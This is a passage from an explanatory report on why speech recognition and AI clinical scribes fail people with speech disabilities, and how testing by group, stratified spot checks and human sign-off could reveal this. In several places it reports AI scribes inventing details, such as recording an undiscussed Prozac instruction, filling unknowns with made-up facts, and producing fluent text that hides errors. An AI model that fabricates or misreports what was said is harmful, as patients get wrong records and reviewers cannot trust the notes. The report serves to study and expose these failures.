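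The effect on summaries therefore has to be estimated from two kinds of evidence. Recognition tests show many more errors for some disabled speakers, and noise tests show that extra errors can lead to unsafe notes. The extra errors for disabled speakers very likely lead to unsafe notes too, but the size of the effect is unknown. Noise makes everyone in the room harder to transcribe, whereas in a consultation with a disabled patient, only the patient's words may be garbled. The summariser might then work out the patient's answers from the clinician's replies, but it might also record the clinician's suggestions as the patient's history.

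### Can a language model repair severely impaired speech?

To repair an error, a language model that sees only the transcript has to find it and then have enough correct words nearby to work out the right one. Suppose it needs the two words on each side to be correct. If 5% of words are wrong, independently of one another, the chance that all four are right is 0.95⁴, or 81%. If 60% are wrong, as is typical for speakers with severe dysarthria in the TORGO test, the chance is 0.4⁴, or less than 3%. Real errors cluster, so some sentences from the same speaker will be nearly perfect and others will have too few correct words for the model to repair them.

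This is one reason to doubt that GPT-4o's success with accents would carry over to severe dysarthria. Another is Alsayegh and Masood's TORGO test. Semantic scores fell along with word accuracy, and even language models that took the audio as input did no better than the best conventional system.

Language models may also do little to improve transcripts of difficult conversations between people without speech disabilities. CHiME-8 had an optional track that allowed large language models, and only one team took part. Its Llama-2 model lowered the average error rate by just 0.5 points, according to Cornell and colleagues. Current models are far more capable than Llama-2, which dates from 2023, and could probably make better use of context. But even a perfect language model can't detect that a plausible word such as "coughing" is wrong unless something else in the conversation or the patient's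 record contradicts it.

Automatic correction can also make errors harder to notice. A clinician who reads "the upper left K9 is measly angulated" knows that something has gone wrong. The orthodontic study treats such errors as less dangerous than those that leave a sensible sentence, such as "upper left canine" for "upper right canine", which could lead a dentist to the wrong tooth. It warns that clinicians may overestimate a transcript's accuracy once correction has made its grammar nearly perfect. If the patient has severe dysarthria, a fluent guess gives the reader no reason to ask again, as an unreadable transcript would.

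Recognition errors are even harder to notice in summaries than in corrected transcripts. In the meeting test, GPT-4o gave the summaries almost the same fluency scores whichever transcript they came from, even when the transcript was missing half its words. Readers can therefore tell almost nothing from a note's fluency about how accurately the software recognized the speaker's words.

A safer design would leave a gap or mark a passage as unclear. Fox and colleagues found many cases where scribes filled an unknown with an invented detail, but they didn't count how often the products flagged the unknown instead. Jiang and colleagues tested a version of their system that had to support important statements with exact quotations from the transcript or leave the field empty. This lowered the share of unsafe notes from 40% to 33% with strong steady noise and from 92% to 71% with loud background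 speech.

The method works against statements that the summariser makes up, but it can't detect errors already in the transcript. If the transcript contains "I take Metformin", the summariser can quote it word for word even if nobody said it. To catch such errors, the system would need to check the audio or keep some measure of the ASR's confidence alongside the transcript. For people with severely impaired speech, such a system might leave much of the note blank, which would be inconvenient but would show staff that they need another way to take the history.

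### Cases reported by patients in England

Some errors have already reached patients. On 31 August 2026, The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* described cases collected by Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, and first reported by the Guardian. One patient was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis, because the scribe had dropped the "null" from the test result "null demyelination". Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. In a fourth case, the scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

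The Next Web describes these as transcription errors and says that no one was misled by a hallucinated fact, but the Prozac case doesn't fit that description. The missing prescription instruction could equally have been in the transcript and dropped by the summariser. Without the recordings and transcripts, nobody can tell which step failed in any of the four cases. The cases also lack information about the patients' disabilities or ages, so they can't show whether disabled people were affected more often.

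Healthwatch's own account is older and gives fewer clinical details. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (16 July 2026) combines a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories from people who chose to respond to a survey. One respondent, a healthcare professional, had found a wrong diagnosis in their own summary. Another said a clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians writing their own notes, and 44 volunteers' stories are not enough to tell.

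The poll found that disabled people were more likely than others to be sceptical of scribes and uncomfortable with them. In one of the stories, a patient with a communication disability checked their AI-generated notes in the NHS app and found that they didn't match "what I intended to say". A speech and language therapist had written to the GP practice twice about the adjustments the patient needed, but the patient said that the GPs were unwilling to meet those needs or didn't know about them. The scribe may have transcribed the patient's speech wrongly or reworded it. The GP may also have misunderstood the patient during the appointment, in which case an accurate scribe would have recorded the misunderstanding.

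## Why an average hides a failing group, and what testing by group requires

Most published accuracy figures, like the cases Healthwatch collected, don't separate disabled people from everyone else. Each figure combines everyone in a test into one number, so a system can recognize a small group's speech very badly without changing that number much.

### Hidden groups in medical images

Medical imaging researchers call this problem hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for data containing unrecognised subsets of cases. These subsets can affect how a model learns, how well it appears to work and what happens to patients.

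Their clearest example is software that looks for a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the software gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect software scores 1. The overall AUC was 0.87, close to the published result. But a radiologist looked through the missed cases and noticed that many had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains, and the AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without.

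Four fifths of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a chest drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients already in treatment. The software performed worst on untreated patients, who needed it most because an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

An average can hide a failing group in speech recognition in the same way, but the errors recur for the same people. Someone with severe dysarthria can get a bad transcript at every appointment, while a patient may have only one X-ray of a collapsed lung in their life.

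A failing group can go unnoticed for three different reasons:

- **Nobody from the group is in the test.** Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, point out that Fair-speech, a collection of voice commands for testing ASR bias, contains no children and no old adults. Analysing the data more cleverly can't fix this. Somebody has to record the missing people.
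- **The group is in the test, but nobody knows which speakers belong to it.** Fair-speech records gender, age, ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic background. Some of its 593 speakers may well have a speech disability, but the data don't say which. Even basic labels are often missing. Lin and colleagues cite a survey of 66 open speech collections in which over a third lacked information on speakers' gender.
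- **The testers have the labels but publish only the total.** Sometimes they have a good reason, as in the first Speech Accessibility Project challenge, where the final test had too few people with some conditions for separate results. When there are enough speakers, this is the cheapest of the three problems to fix, because it only takes a new table.

### How an average improves while a group gets worse

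Suppose that 2% of the words in a test come from speakers with a WER of 51%, about the best that any service managed for severe dysarthria in the TORGO test. Everyone else has a WER of 5%. The pooled WER is

0.02 × 51% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.92%

The developer then releases an update that helps most people a little and harms the small group a lot:

0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 4% = 5.52%

The published figure improves by 0.4 points, although the system now gets four fifths of the small group's words wrong. If the update had got all of their words wrong, the pooled WER would have been 2% + 3.92% = 5.92%, the same as before the update.

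When a group speaks a share *p* of the words, a gain for everyone else that is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as large as the group's loss cancels out that loss in the average. Here that fraction is 1/49, so a gain of 0.6 points for everyone else offsets a loss of 29 points for the group.

Counting each person once can help. In the aphasia audit by Mei and colleagues, controls said nearly four times as much per turn as speakers with aphasia. At that ratio, a group with 2% of the words makes up about 7% of the speakers:

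| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Small group | 51% | 80% |
| Everyone else | 5% | 4% |
| Pooled WER | 5.92% | 5.52% |
| Speaker-averaged WER | 8.2% | 9.3% |

The speaker-averaged figure gets worse, as it should. But if the group made up only 2% of the speakers, that figure would also fall, from 5.92% to 5.52%. Averaging by speaker makes the problem less likely but does not remove it.

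In real systems, the average error rate has fallen while some groups' error rates rose. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a Dutch model on adult native speech, then added copies of the recordings at 90% and 110% of their original speed. The average WER for five groups of speakers reading aloud fell from 40.0% to 38.6%. It fell most for native children, from 41.6% to 35.1%, but rose for non-native adults, from 57.2% to 58.5%. Fine-tuning the small version of Whisper on the same adult speech also slightly lowered the average WER for reading aloud, but raised it for three of the five groups.

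A similar case involves children with a cleft lip or palate. For *Fairness Evaluation of Edge-AI Implementation for Cleft Lip and Palate Speech ASR*, Bhattacharjee, Deka and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small Whisper model on different mixtures of speech. Adding severely affected speech to the mixture lowered the pooled WER from 22.82% to 22.72%. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of errors:

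| Speech in the test | Words | Errors without severe speech in training | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 250 | 12 | 12 |
| Mildly affected | 253 | 20 | 17 |
| Moderately affected | 254 | 52 | 65 |
| Severely affected | 242 | 144 | 133 |
| All | 999 | 228 | 227 |

Total errors fell by one, but the moderate group had 13 more errors while the mild and severe groups together had 14 fewer. With so few words, the moderate group's increase could be chance, but someone who saw only the pooled figure would not know to check.

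### Scores that are meant to measure fairness

Researchers have proposed many ways to measure inequality between groups with a single number. Lin and colleagues describe measures such as the largest difference between any two groups' error rates, the groups' average distance from the mean, and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The largest difference is the most useful for finding a failing group because it doesn't average the worst-off group with the others. All of these measures depend on choosing the right groups, and Lin and colleagues warn that a narrow gap means little if a system does badly for everyone.

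The Dutch study contains an example of that. One of its bias measures is the average difference between the WER of the five groups and that of typical adults. For people talking to a machine, the untuned Whisper model had a bias of 1.6 points, against 21.5 for the best model that Patel and colleagues trained themselves. Yet their model made fewer errors for each of the five groups. Whisper looked fairer because its WER for typical adults, measured on telephone conversations, was 54%, compared with 20% for their model.

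The cleft palate study has a milder version of the same problem. Its fairness score combines the pooled WER with the gap in WER between typical and cleft speech. The model with the best score was trained only on cleft speech. Its gap was 1.6 points smaller than that of another model with the same pooled WER, but 1.2 of those points came from more errors on typical speech.

A fairness score can therefore be a useful warning, but it can't replace a table of each group's error rate. The table shows which groups the system recognizes poorly and whether a smaller gap has come with fewer errors for them.

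### The clinician and the patient in one score

An average can also hide a failure within a single conversation. Suppose that in a consultation of 1,500 words, the clinician speaks 1,200 with a WER of 4%, and a patient with dysarthria speaks 300 with a WER of 50%. The transcript would have 48 errors in the clinician's speech and 150 in the patient's, for an overall WER of 13.2%. Whisper large-v3 had a higher WER, 16.5%, on the clean recordings in the consultation test by Jiang and colleagues, so by the usual measure the transcript would look fairly good, even though half of the patient's words are transcribed wrongly.

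Some evidence suggests that systems transcribe patients less accurately than clinicians. In *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025) used 162 recordings made on mobile phones in the wards and consulting rooms of an Indian psychiatric and neurological hospital. They split one system's transcripts by speaker and found that Sarvam's Saarika 2.5 had a median WER of 56.75% for patients and 50.45% for doctors and therapists. The gap was about 11 percentage points in Hindi, 10 in Kannada and 3 in English.

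The direction of this result is plausible, because patients tend to give short, hesitant answers in everyday language while clinicians use more predictable phrases. The size is much less certain. The recordings contain 110 patients but only seven clinicians, so the clinicians' figure may mostly reflect a few individual voices, and the phone may often have been closer to one speaker than to the other. Both rates for English are also well above the same system's 34% on whole English conversations, perhaps because splitting the transcripts by timestamp assigned some words to the wrong person. Saarika did badly on everyone, so its pooled score wouldn't have hidden much. A pooled score hides the most when a system is very good for clinicians and very bad for a particular patient.

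Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate system in the study, had far lower error rates, including 14% for English. But it didn't supply a time for each word, so Kumar and colleagues couldn't split its errors by speaker to measure how accurately it had transcribed the patients. Anyone testing a scribe can avoid this problem by having a human transcriber mark who said what, or by giving each speaker a separate microphone.

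### Comparing like with like

Once testers have figures for each group, they still have to work out what a difference between them means. Herron and colleagues give an invented example in which one man in 20 in a test has Parkinson's disease but only one woman in 100. If we assume a WER of 50% for people with Parkinson's and 5% for everyone else, men average 7.25% and women 5.45%. A tester who didn't know about the Parkinson's would conclude that the system is worse for men.

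Something like this seems to have happened with Fair-speech. Herron and colleagues ran its recordings through Whisper medium and two other models, and found that error rates were about twice as high for men as for women. Speakers aged 31 to 45 also had higher error rates than every other age group, which is suspicious because voices change very little in middle age. When the researchers compared only people who were alike in every other recorded respect, both gaps largely disappeared, but Black speakers' higher error rates did not. Comparing two middle-aged groups is a useful check, because a gap between them suggests that they differ in something other than age.

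Recording quality also needs to be similar across groups. If a hospital records its patients with aphasia on a ward and the control speakers in a studio, the difference in WER will be partly due to the recording conditions. But testers can also screen recordings too strictly. Herron and colleagues removed every recording in which the voice was less than 10 decibels louder than the background. This is reasonable for comparing accents, but in a test of people with Parkinson's disease it would remove many of those whose illness has made their voices quiet.

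The same goes for wording. Having everyone read the same sentences isolates the effect of the voice, which may be most of what matters for dysarthria. But people with aphasia have trouble with the words themselves, so a test with identical wording would leave out much of their difficulty. A matched comparison helps establish what causes the errors, but a hospital that wants to know how accurate the system will be for its patients also needs an unmatched one.

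### How many people a test needs

Herron and colleagues insist that testers calculate an error rate for each speaker first and then compare the speakers. Two hundred recordings of one person are not 200 independent pieces of evidence, because that person's voice affects all of them. Lin and colleagues recommend estimating uncertainty with the speaker-level bootstrap, which accounts for this. The tester repeatedly draws a new sample of speakers from the test, with repeats allowed, keeping each speaker's recordings together, and sees how much the result varies.

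The number of speakers each group needs follows from a standard formula:

n > 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d²

Here *d* is the difference in WER that the test should be able to detect and *s* is the standard deviation of WER between speakers. The value z_a depends on how small a risk of a false alarm the tester will accept, and z_b on the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Herron and colleagues take a 5% risk of a false alarm, an 80% chance of detection, a standard deviation of 15 points and a difference of 10 points. They get about 35 speakers per group:

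2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.10² ≈ 35

They call this a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, but their number of speakers matches a two-sided test. The one-sided value of z_a is 1.64, which gives about 28 speakers. The larger, two-sided number is the better guide because differences can go in the unexpected direction, as when Flemish older adults had lower error rates than teenagers.

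The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. People with the same disability often differ from one another more than typical speakers do, so a standard deviation of 25 points may be more realistic for some conditions:

| Difference to detect | Speakers per group if s is 15 points | Speakers per group if s is 25 points |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 2 | 6 |
| 20 points | 9 | 25 |
| 10 points | 35 | 98 |
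| 5 points | 141 | 392 |

The formula is too optimistic for very small groups, so a test with two people wouldn't be reliable. But a dozen people with severe dysarthria and a dozen controls would be enough to reveal a gap as large as the one in TORGO (the top row), and a developer with a small budget could run that test. It wouldn't measure the gap precisely or show which of two similar products is better. Still, the difficulty of recruiting hundreds of people doesn't excuse a developer for missing a failure of that size.

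Recording each person for longer is much easier than finding more people, but it soon stops helping. The variation in speakers' measured error rates has two parts:

s² = (real differences between speakers)² + (variation between one speaker's recordings)² / m

where *m* is the number of recordings per speaker. More recordings shrink only the second part. Suppose that real differences between speakers have a standard deviation of 15 points and one speaker's recordings vary by 30 points. To detect a 10-point difference, a test with ten recordings per person needs about 49 people in each group. With 100 recordings it needs 37, and with 1,000 it still needs 35.

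Dividing speakers into finer groups requires a larger test. A developer might reasonably want separate results for five conditions, three levels of severity, two age bands and two genders. That makes 60 groups, which at 35 speakers each would require 2,100 people. The first Speech Accessibility Project challenge had 524 for training and testing combined. The tester should also expect about three false alarms at the usual 5% level, unless they correct for the number of comparisons.

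Herron and colleagues had this problem with Fair-speech, where many first languages had too few speakers for any conclusion, so they merged the rare languages into an "other" category. They later stopped splitting people by gender, age and socioeconomic background after finding that these made little difference. Merging groups is sensible when they are alike, but it can hide a failing group when they aren't. In the aphasia results, for example, the ranking of products for mild aphasia didn't hold for the most severe type. A regression on all the speakers together needs fewer people than analyzing each group separately, because everyone contributes to the estimate for each factor. However, it requires assuming how the factors combine, for instance that age has the same effect on people with and without dysarthria.

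When a test has too few disabled speakers to split by severity, age and gender, it should probably split them by severity first. In TORGO, the difference between mild and severe dysarthria was over 50 points on every service, far more than any difference by age or gender in the studies so far.

### The people testers remove as outliers

Herron and colleagues' suggestion that testers may want to leave out people with extreme error rates is risky for disabled speakers. In their own analysis, they removed every speaker and every utterance more than three standard deviations above the mean. Some speakers had an average WER of over 100%, which the researchers attributed to something peculiar to those speakers.

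This is reasonable because Herron and colleagues want to know how a system usually performs for a group, and one odd case can obscure that. In a group of only eight people, one person with a broken microphone can double the average error, and the tester may blame the system for a fault in the recording.

The trouble is that the odd case may be the person the system serves worst. Fair-speech has no information on health, so a speaker with dysarthria would show up only as an outlier. The rule can also remove a whole group. Suppose that a share *p* of speakers all have an error rate *d* points higher than everyone else's, and that there is no other variation. The number of standard deviations by which they exceed the mean is

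(1 − p)d / (d√(p(1 − p))) = √((1 − p)/p)

The size of the gap cancels out, so whenever the group makes up less than 10% of the speakers, the result is more than three and the rule removes the whole group. In the earlier example, the failing group is 7% of the speakers, so it is removed. The speaker-averaged WER then goes from 5% before the update to 4% after it, and an update that made recognition much worse for some people looks like an improvement for everyone. Real error rates vary within both groups, so the 10% limit isn't sharp, but such a rule still tends to remove a small group with very high error rates.

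The rule also doesn't help in small groups, where the argument for it is strongest. In a group of ten or fewer people, nobody's error rate can be more than three standard deviations above the group's mean, so applying the rule within the group can't remove the one person with the broken microphone.

It would be better to listen to the recordings. If the audio is faulty, the tester can exclude the speaker and say so in the report. If the audio is fine, the speaker should stay, even with a WER over 100%, which usually means the system invented or repeated a lot of text. A test report can give the median WER to show what is usual for a group, and the number of people with a WER above, say, 30%. Testers can count these people without knowing anything about their disabilities, and the count would have exposed the update in the example straight away.

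Herron and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out people with health conditions, and that ignoring groups with too little data reinforces the discrimination behind the gap.

### Looking for failing groups without labels

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to uncover a hidden group. Experts can list the subgroups that might matter and label the test data for each, but this works only for groups someone has thought of. A reviewer can look through the errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the chest drains, but could easily miss a rare one. Software can also sort the cases into clusters and compare their error rates. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 17% of the collapsed-lung cases in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so a person inspecting both would have had a good chance of spotting the reason for the gap. The same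 method found nothing useful on X-rays of bones and joints.

In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues at Amazon (2022) grouped speakers by voice. They used a neural network to turn recordings of people saying a voice assistant's wake word into lists of numbers, so that similar voices got similar numbers. They then sorted the speakers into 50 clusters and ranked the clusters by the ASR system's confidence scores for its transcripts. The five clusters with the lowest confidence contained 10% of the data and had a WER 65% higher than the rest. Grouping people by the population of their ZIP code picked out only 0.8% of the data, with a WER 42% higher, though on a different set of recordings.

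The method is cheap, and it finds groups that census categories would miss. It could still overlook the people with the most severe disabilities:

- Someone who can't say the wake word never enters the data, a problem that also affected the Alexa study.
- For their main test sets, the researchers discarded the 3.9% of utterances with the lowest confidence as probable noise. Some of them may have been speech that the system couldn't recognise at all.
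- The clusters depend on how a voice sounds. A person with aphasia may sound like anyone else and differ only in the choice and order of words.
- A fluent wrong guess can have high confidence. Ranking by confidence finds speakers whom the system is unsure about, which is not quite the same as speakers it gets wrong.

Dheram and colleagues also found that human transcribers disagreed more often on speech from the low-confidence clusters. Three people transcribed each utterance independently, and any two of them disagreed on 26.7% of utterances in those clusters, compared with 20.0% of the rest. Some apparent ASR errors may therefore be mistakes in the reference transcripts, which makes the measured error rates least certain for the speakers who are hardest to recognise.

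Clustering on the recogniser's own internal representation can also miss a failing group because the recogniser learns to ignore who is speaking. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes the same problem in medical imaging, where networks learn to ignore variation that doesn't matter for their task, even though it may define the failing group. Dheram and colleagues avoided this problem by using a network that had learned to tell speakers apart.

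Even a successful search produces only a cluster number. Because no information about speakers was available, *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition through unsupervised clustering* (2023) gave its model each recording's cluster as an extra input in training. The paper states that the contents of each cluster are unknown. This protects privacy, but it means nobody can say whether the method helps people with dysarthria.

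A more direct option is to group recordings by features that software can measure, such as speaking speed, volume and pause length. Herron and colleagues suggest speaking speed as one alternative to demographic labels. For some purposes, grouping by these features may work better than grouping by diagnosis. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures in medical imaging don't always line up with the categories developers have on record, and a system that cuts people off after a two-second pause will fail anyone who pauses that long, whatever the cause. Long silences raised error rates in the aphasia audit, and a developer could already publish results by pause length without asking anyone about their health. However, measurements of pauses and speed capture little about blurred consonants, so they wouldn't replace a test with people who have dysarthria.

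### The privacy cost of knowing who is disabled

People have good reasons not to tell a company that they are disabled. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) cites a field experiment in which mentioning a disability in a job application led to 26% fewer positive replies, although the disability was unlikely to affect the work. The usual ways of anonymizing data also protect disabled people less well. For example, k-anonymity makes personal details less specific until each record matches at least *k* − 1 others, but *AI and Accessibility* (2019) warns that this may not work for small disability populations. If only one person in a town has a rare condition, removing their name does little to hide who they are.

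Voice recordings are hard to make anonymous because software can recognise the speaker's voice. *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification* (2022) tested this on more than 3,800 people and found that speech disorders as a whole made people easier to re-identify. Adults with dysphonia, a disorder of the voice itself, were at greater risk than healthy speakers. People with dysarthria, which can slur speech, were at about the same risk as healthy speakers, so a recording that an ASR system can't transcribe may still reveal who is talking.

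As a result, the people a test most needs to include may stay out of it, and there is already less evidence about them. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) found disability data sparse even for speech disorders, where the need is obvious. European data protection law also usually treats information about a disability as health data, which has special protection, and *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021) reports researchers' concerns that such rules may inhibit attempts to measure unfair treatment.

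The European Union has now loosened its limits on processing sensitive data. Its Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. A new article lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, developers of high-risk systems can do so only if synthetic or anonymous data would not be adequate. Re-use of the data must also be limited, and the developer must delete it once the bias is corrected.

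The European Disability Forum objects that organisations can do this without consent and will largely decide for themselves when it is necessary. Its *Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) gives the example of recordings of people with atypical speech, which companies could exploit without giving the speakers a choice or paying them. The duty to delete recordings also makes it harder to check updates. An update can make a system worse, as happened with Microsoft's Dutch speech recognition, and a developer who has deleted the recordings can't run the same test on the next version.

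Developers can avoid much of this conflict by not trying to label their customers. A test needs labels only for the people in it. A few dozen volunteers per group are enough to detect large failures, and they can agree to the use of their recordings and be paid for them. Developers wouldn't need to hold the recordings, because an independent body could keep them on a private server, as the Speech Accessibility Project did for its challenge, and test every new version of a product on them.

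Volunteers will still be mostly people who can read a consent form and decide for themselves. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019) asks whether informed consent is possible for people with some intellectual disabilities, and what to do if it isn't. The same question applies to people with advanced dementia or severe aphasia, many of whom are likely to have the highest error rates.

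## Whether spot checks and human sign-off can find the failure

An organisation that has never tested its scribe on disabled volunteers might still hope to find out from its own notes whether the scribe is failing a group of speakers. In a spot check, reviewers examine a small sample of notes, usually chosen at random or because they are easy to get. In sign-off, the clinician or social worker who held the conversation reads and approves every note before it enters the record.

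### The chance that a spot check catches anything

A spot check can find the failure only if the sample includes a note about someone in the group and that note contains a serious error. The reviewer then has to notice the error, and someone has to link such errors to the group instead of treating each as a one-off.

The chance of getting through the first three steps is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the group's share of all notes, *e* the share of the group's notes that contain a serious error, and *r* the chance that a reviewer notices such an error. The chance of catching at least one of the group's errors in *n* randomly chosen notes is

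1 − (1 − p e r)ⁿ

Here is an example with assumed numbers. The group supplies 2% of the notes, 30% of its notes contain a serious error, reviewers notice 40% of those errors, and the organisation reviews 50 notes:

p e r = 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.0024

1 − 0.9976⁵⁰ ≈ 11%

On average, only one of the 50 notes comes from the group, and there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none does. Better reviewers would therefore help only a little. Even a reviewer who noticed every error would have only a 26% chance of catching one from the group. With the original reviewers, the organisation would need to check about 1,250 notes to have a 95% chance of catching one.

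Real spot checks can be larger than 50 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for omissions, invented text and other errors. With the assumed numbers, a sample of that size would contain about seven notes from the group, two of them with a serious error. The reviewers would have a little over a 50% chance of catching at least one.

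The overall result of such a check can look reassuring even if the system often fails for a small group. Medical Economics (2026) describes a pilot in which 94.7% of notes had no serious error. That rate could have been only 70% for a group that supplied 2% of the notes and 95.2% for everyone else.

The group's share of the notes may also be smaller than its share of the people an organisation serves. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), an article about the Ada Lovelace Institute's research, reports that some social workers choose not to use transcription tools with certain families. If staff find that a tool can't follow someone and go back to writing their own notes, they protect that person from its errors, but they also remove evidence of the problem from any later sample.

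### Why one caught error doesn't reveal a pattern

Suppose 3% of notes for people outside the group contain a serious error, and reviewers are equally good at noticing errors in everyone's notes. In a sample of 50 notes, they would catch an average of 0.59 errors in other people's notes and 0.12 in the group's. About five out of six caught errors would come from outside the group because the group is so small.

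Suppose the reviewers are lucky enough to find that a note about a patient with aphasia lists a drug the patient doesn't take. This is some evidence that the system has a problem with aphasia, since such an error is ten times as likely at an error rate of 30% as at 3%. But the patient may also be 80 years old, have a strong regional accent and have spoken on a noisy ward. The error is just as consistent with a problem affecting any of those groups, or with an ordinary mistake. The chance of finding two or more errors from patients with aphasia in the same 50 notes is only about 1 in 150.

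A much larger sample doesn't solve this by itself. In 1,250 notes, the reviewers would catch about three errors in the 25 notes from patients with aphasia and 15 in the other 1,225. That tenfold difference in error rate is unlikely to be chance, but the reviewers can see it only if they know which patients have aphasia. Otherwise they have 18 assorted errors, and will probably fix each one without looking for a pattern.

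### Drawing the sample from the group

A stratified sample draws a set number of notes from each group, however small the group is. If all 50 notes in the example came from the failing group, the chance of catching at least one of its errors would rise from 11% to 99.8%, and 24 notes would be enough for a 95% chance.

Reviewing 50 notes from the group and 50 from other people would be better. Under the same assumptions, the reviewers would catch about six errors in the first set and fewer than one in the second, so they could compare the two groups as well as list the mistakes. This would take twice as much work as the original check, but less than a tenth as much as reviewing 1,250 notes.

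The advantage remains when reviewers are much better or worse than assumed:

| Chance of noticing an error (*r*) | Chance of a catch in 50 random notes | Random notes needed for a 95% chance | Chance of a catch in 50 notes from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | about 5,000 | 78% |
| 40% | 11% | about 1,250 | 99.8% |
| 90% | 24% | about 550 | over 99.9% |

The organisation has to know where to find the group, but it may not need new medical labels. A hospital could take notes from its stroke, Parkinson's and memory clinics, which would include many people with aphasia, dysarthria or dementia. A council could ask its social workers to name clients whom strangers find hard to understand. Either method would miss some people and include others whose speech is clear, which lowers *e*. The sample would still contain far more of the group than a random one.

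The 50 notes should also come from many different people. The formula treats each note as independent, but a scribe that gets one of a person's notes wrong will probably get others wrong too. As an extreme case, suppose it gets every note wrong for 30% of people with aphasia and every note right for the rest. A sample of ten notes from each of five people would then have a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of including only people for whom it works. A sample of one note from each of 50 people would almost certainly include someone for whom it fails.

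A more serious problem is that *r* may be lower for the group than for everyone else. Suppose reviewers notice 60% of the errors in notes about people with clear speech, but only 10% when they can't easily tell what the person said. If the true error rates are 3% and 30%, the reviewers will find errors in 1.8% and 3% of the notes. The tenfold difference then looks less than twofold, and a sample of 50 notes per group couldn't distinguish that from chance.

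### How often reviewers notice errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) measured something close to *r* by planting errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians each handled 18 messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 physicians failed to address each error adequately. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

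That puts *r* at about a third for this task, fairly close to the 40% in the example. Unlike someone signing off a scribe's note, the physicians hadn't spoken to the patient, which put them at a disadvantage. But they had the patient's own words in writing, which a reviewer of a garbled conversation doesn't have.

Reviewers can miss errors even with the original evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and disregard information that contradicts it. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of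 the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

Reading a mammogram requires more judgement than comparing a note with a conversation, so the effect may differ in size when people check notes, but it is probably in the same direction. The review also suggests that fluent text might strengthen automation bias, though none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

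The best evidence that careful human checking can work comes from *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare. It cites a study in which checking notes produced by ASR reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Raw ASR errors may also be easier to spot than errors in a fluent AI summary.

The same review warns that omissions may be especially hard to notice, since the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. This is a particular problem for disabled speakers, because a summariser is likely to leave out words that were garbled in transcription.

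### Reading the note or listening to the recording

The errors a reviewer can find also depend on what they compare the note with. With only the note, they can catch statements that are implausible or contradict one another. With the transcript as well, they can catch what the summariser added or left out. But if the ASR transcribed "choking" as "coughing", the note will match the transcript, and the reviewer will need the recording or someone's memory of the conversation to find the mistake.

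Checking a transcript against the recording may not show whether it is correct. In *Written evidence (POL0002)*, a submission to a House of Lords committee about transcripts in criminal courts, Harrington explains that people rely more on context when speech is indistinct, and easily convince themselves that they heard what they expected. In one case, the police thought a recording was about weights of drugs, but an independent expert found that the speakers were discussing how much they could lift in the gym.

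A reviewer who has just read "coughing" in an AI note is in a similar position to those police officers. If the patient's consonants are blurred, the reviewer may hear "coughing" too and mark the note correct. Forensic experts reduce this risk by starting without case information and writing several drafts before they learn more. A spot check could borrow the first step by having someone write down what the patient said before seeing the note.

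Full expert transcription would be far too slow for this purpose. Harrington reports that indistinct audio can take 60 to 100 times its length to transcribe, so ten minutes of speech could take 10 to 17 hours. But clinic recordings should usually be much better than the covert police recordings behind that estimate. Reviewers could also check only the few passages about medicines, allergies and symptoms the patient denied, and ask someone who knows the patient to listen to anything they can't make out.

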